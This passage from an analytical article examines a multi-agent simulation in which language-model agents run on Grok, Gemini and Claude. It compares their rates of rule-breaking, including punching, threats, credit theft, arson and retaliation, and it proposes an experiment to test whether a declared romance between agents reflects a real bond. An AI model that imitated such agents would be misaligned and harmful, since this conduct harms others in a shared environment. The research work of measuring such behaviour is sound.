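Grok's behaviour changed most. Its three agents in the mixed world committed ten violations in 2,277 actions. At the all-Grok world's rate, they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained them. Another possible reason is that fewer of their neighbours hit back, which would have made chains of retaliation less likely. In the all-Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back at once. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits.

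Roles could also explain part of the difference. Flora's instructions suggested using resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals, and Anchor's told it to create conflict, if necessary by physical confrontation. Grok played both roles in its own world, but Gemini played them in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher, Kade, broke rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07 per cent on Claude. But the model alone cannot explain the conduct of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, because they differed greatly. Flora broke rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions, Mira in 3.1 per cent and Anchor in 0.6 per cent.

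The change in Claude's behavior depends on three actions by one agent, Kade. Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world and none in 1,826 in the Claude world. But an agent with the mixed-world rate would still have about a one in four chance of committing none in 1,826 actions, so the sequence of events is better evidence than the rates.

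Kade aimed all three of its violations at the agent that had burned its home. That looks more like retaliation than a new habit of crime, though Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its neighbours. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed world, committed no violations. Neither agent made a confirmed false plea there, so by that measure Claude agents behaved better among other models.

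Akkil and colleagues also consider whether the mixed population developed some restraint, because its crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Emergence AI links the levelling off to the deaths of seven agents, which would be enough to explain it, particularly if Mira was one of them.

Some behaviour in the mixed world was kinder. Lovely made 47 additions to a brick monument to agents that had died. The dead agents could not repay Lovely, but they could not benefit from the monument either, and Lovely's role description included instructions to preserve the town's history and create rituals. Lovely and Kade also published a letter welcoming a new resident called Lux. Lux was only a proposal and never arrived, so the letter's warmth is not evidence of how they would have treated it.

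### Testing a bond by what it changes

In *Project Sid* (2024), an earlier series of simulations, the company Altera placed language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. In one test, a chef treated the other agents according to how much they liked it. The chef's behaviour is better evidence of a social tie than a declared label, but it does not show gratitude as defined here, because an agent can like the chef without having helped it. A test for gratitude would have to keep the others' affection equal and vary which of them had done the chef a favour. Project Sid also ran for only four hours, or 12 days in the game, which is a short time for testing lasting attachment.

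Emergence World ran for longer, but the published evidence about Mira and Flora is an anecdote that stood out afterwards. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so five worlds contain 225. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of declaring a romance (an invented figure), there would be about a 90 per cent chance of at least one romance across the five worlds. The designers also put "romantic_partner" on the list and encouraged agents to kiss and flirt, so the romance didn't arise unprompted.

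Once declared, a relationship label reappears in the agent's prompt at every turn. A language model told that Flora is its romantic partner will tend to write what a romantic partner would do, so the label could preserve the appearance of attachment even if neither agent did anything for the other. In the primate simulation, by contrast, liking faded unless the partner kept grooming.

The plot is also familiar from human writing, which has many stories about lovers who turn against a corrupt town and about guilty partners who leave a last message. The arson tool's description fits such a story, since it limits the tool to agents whose character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could continue this story without having formed any attachment to the other agent.

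An experimenter could test the bond by saving the simulation's state just after two agents, Mira and Flora, declare a romance, then running it many times from that point. In each run, Mira and another resident, Anvil, would have no credits and too little energy to last the day. Flora would have one credit more than it needed for its next recharge, so it could rescue only one of them. Its choice would have to stay private, and Mira would have to be unable to repay it.

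If Flora usually saved Mira, the experimenter would repeat the runs with the romantic label deleted but the memories of their shared past intact. If Flora then saved Anvil as often as Mira, its preference depended on the label. If it still usually saved Mira, their history mattered, and the experimenter could delete memories of particular favours to find out which ones affected the choice.

The comparison would also need other models and many more runs. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank because they report only one run per world, and they used fast, cheaper versions rather than each developer's strongest model. Their repeated runs produced broadly similar societies, with similar levels of crime and survival, but this does not show that the same two agents would become partners again.
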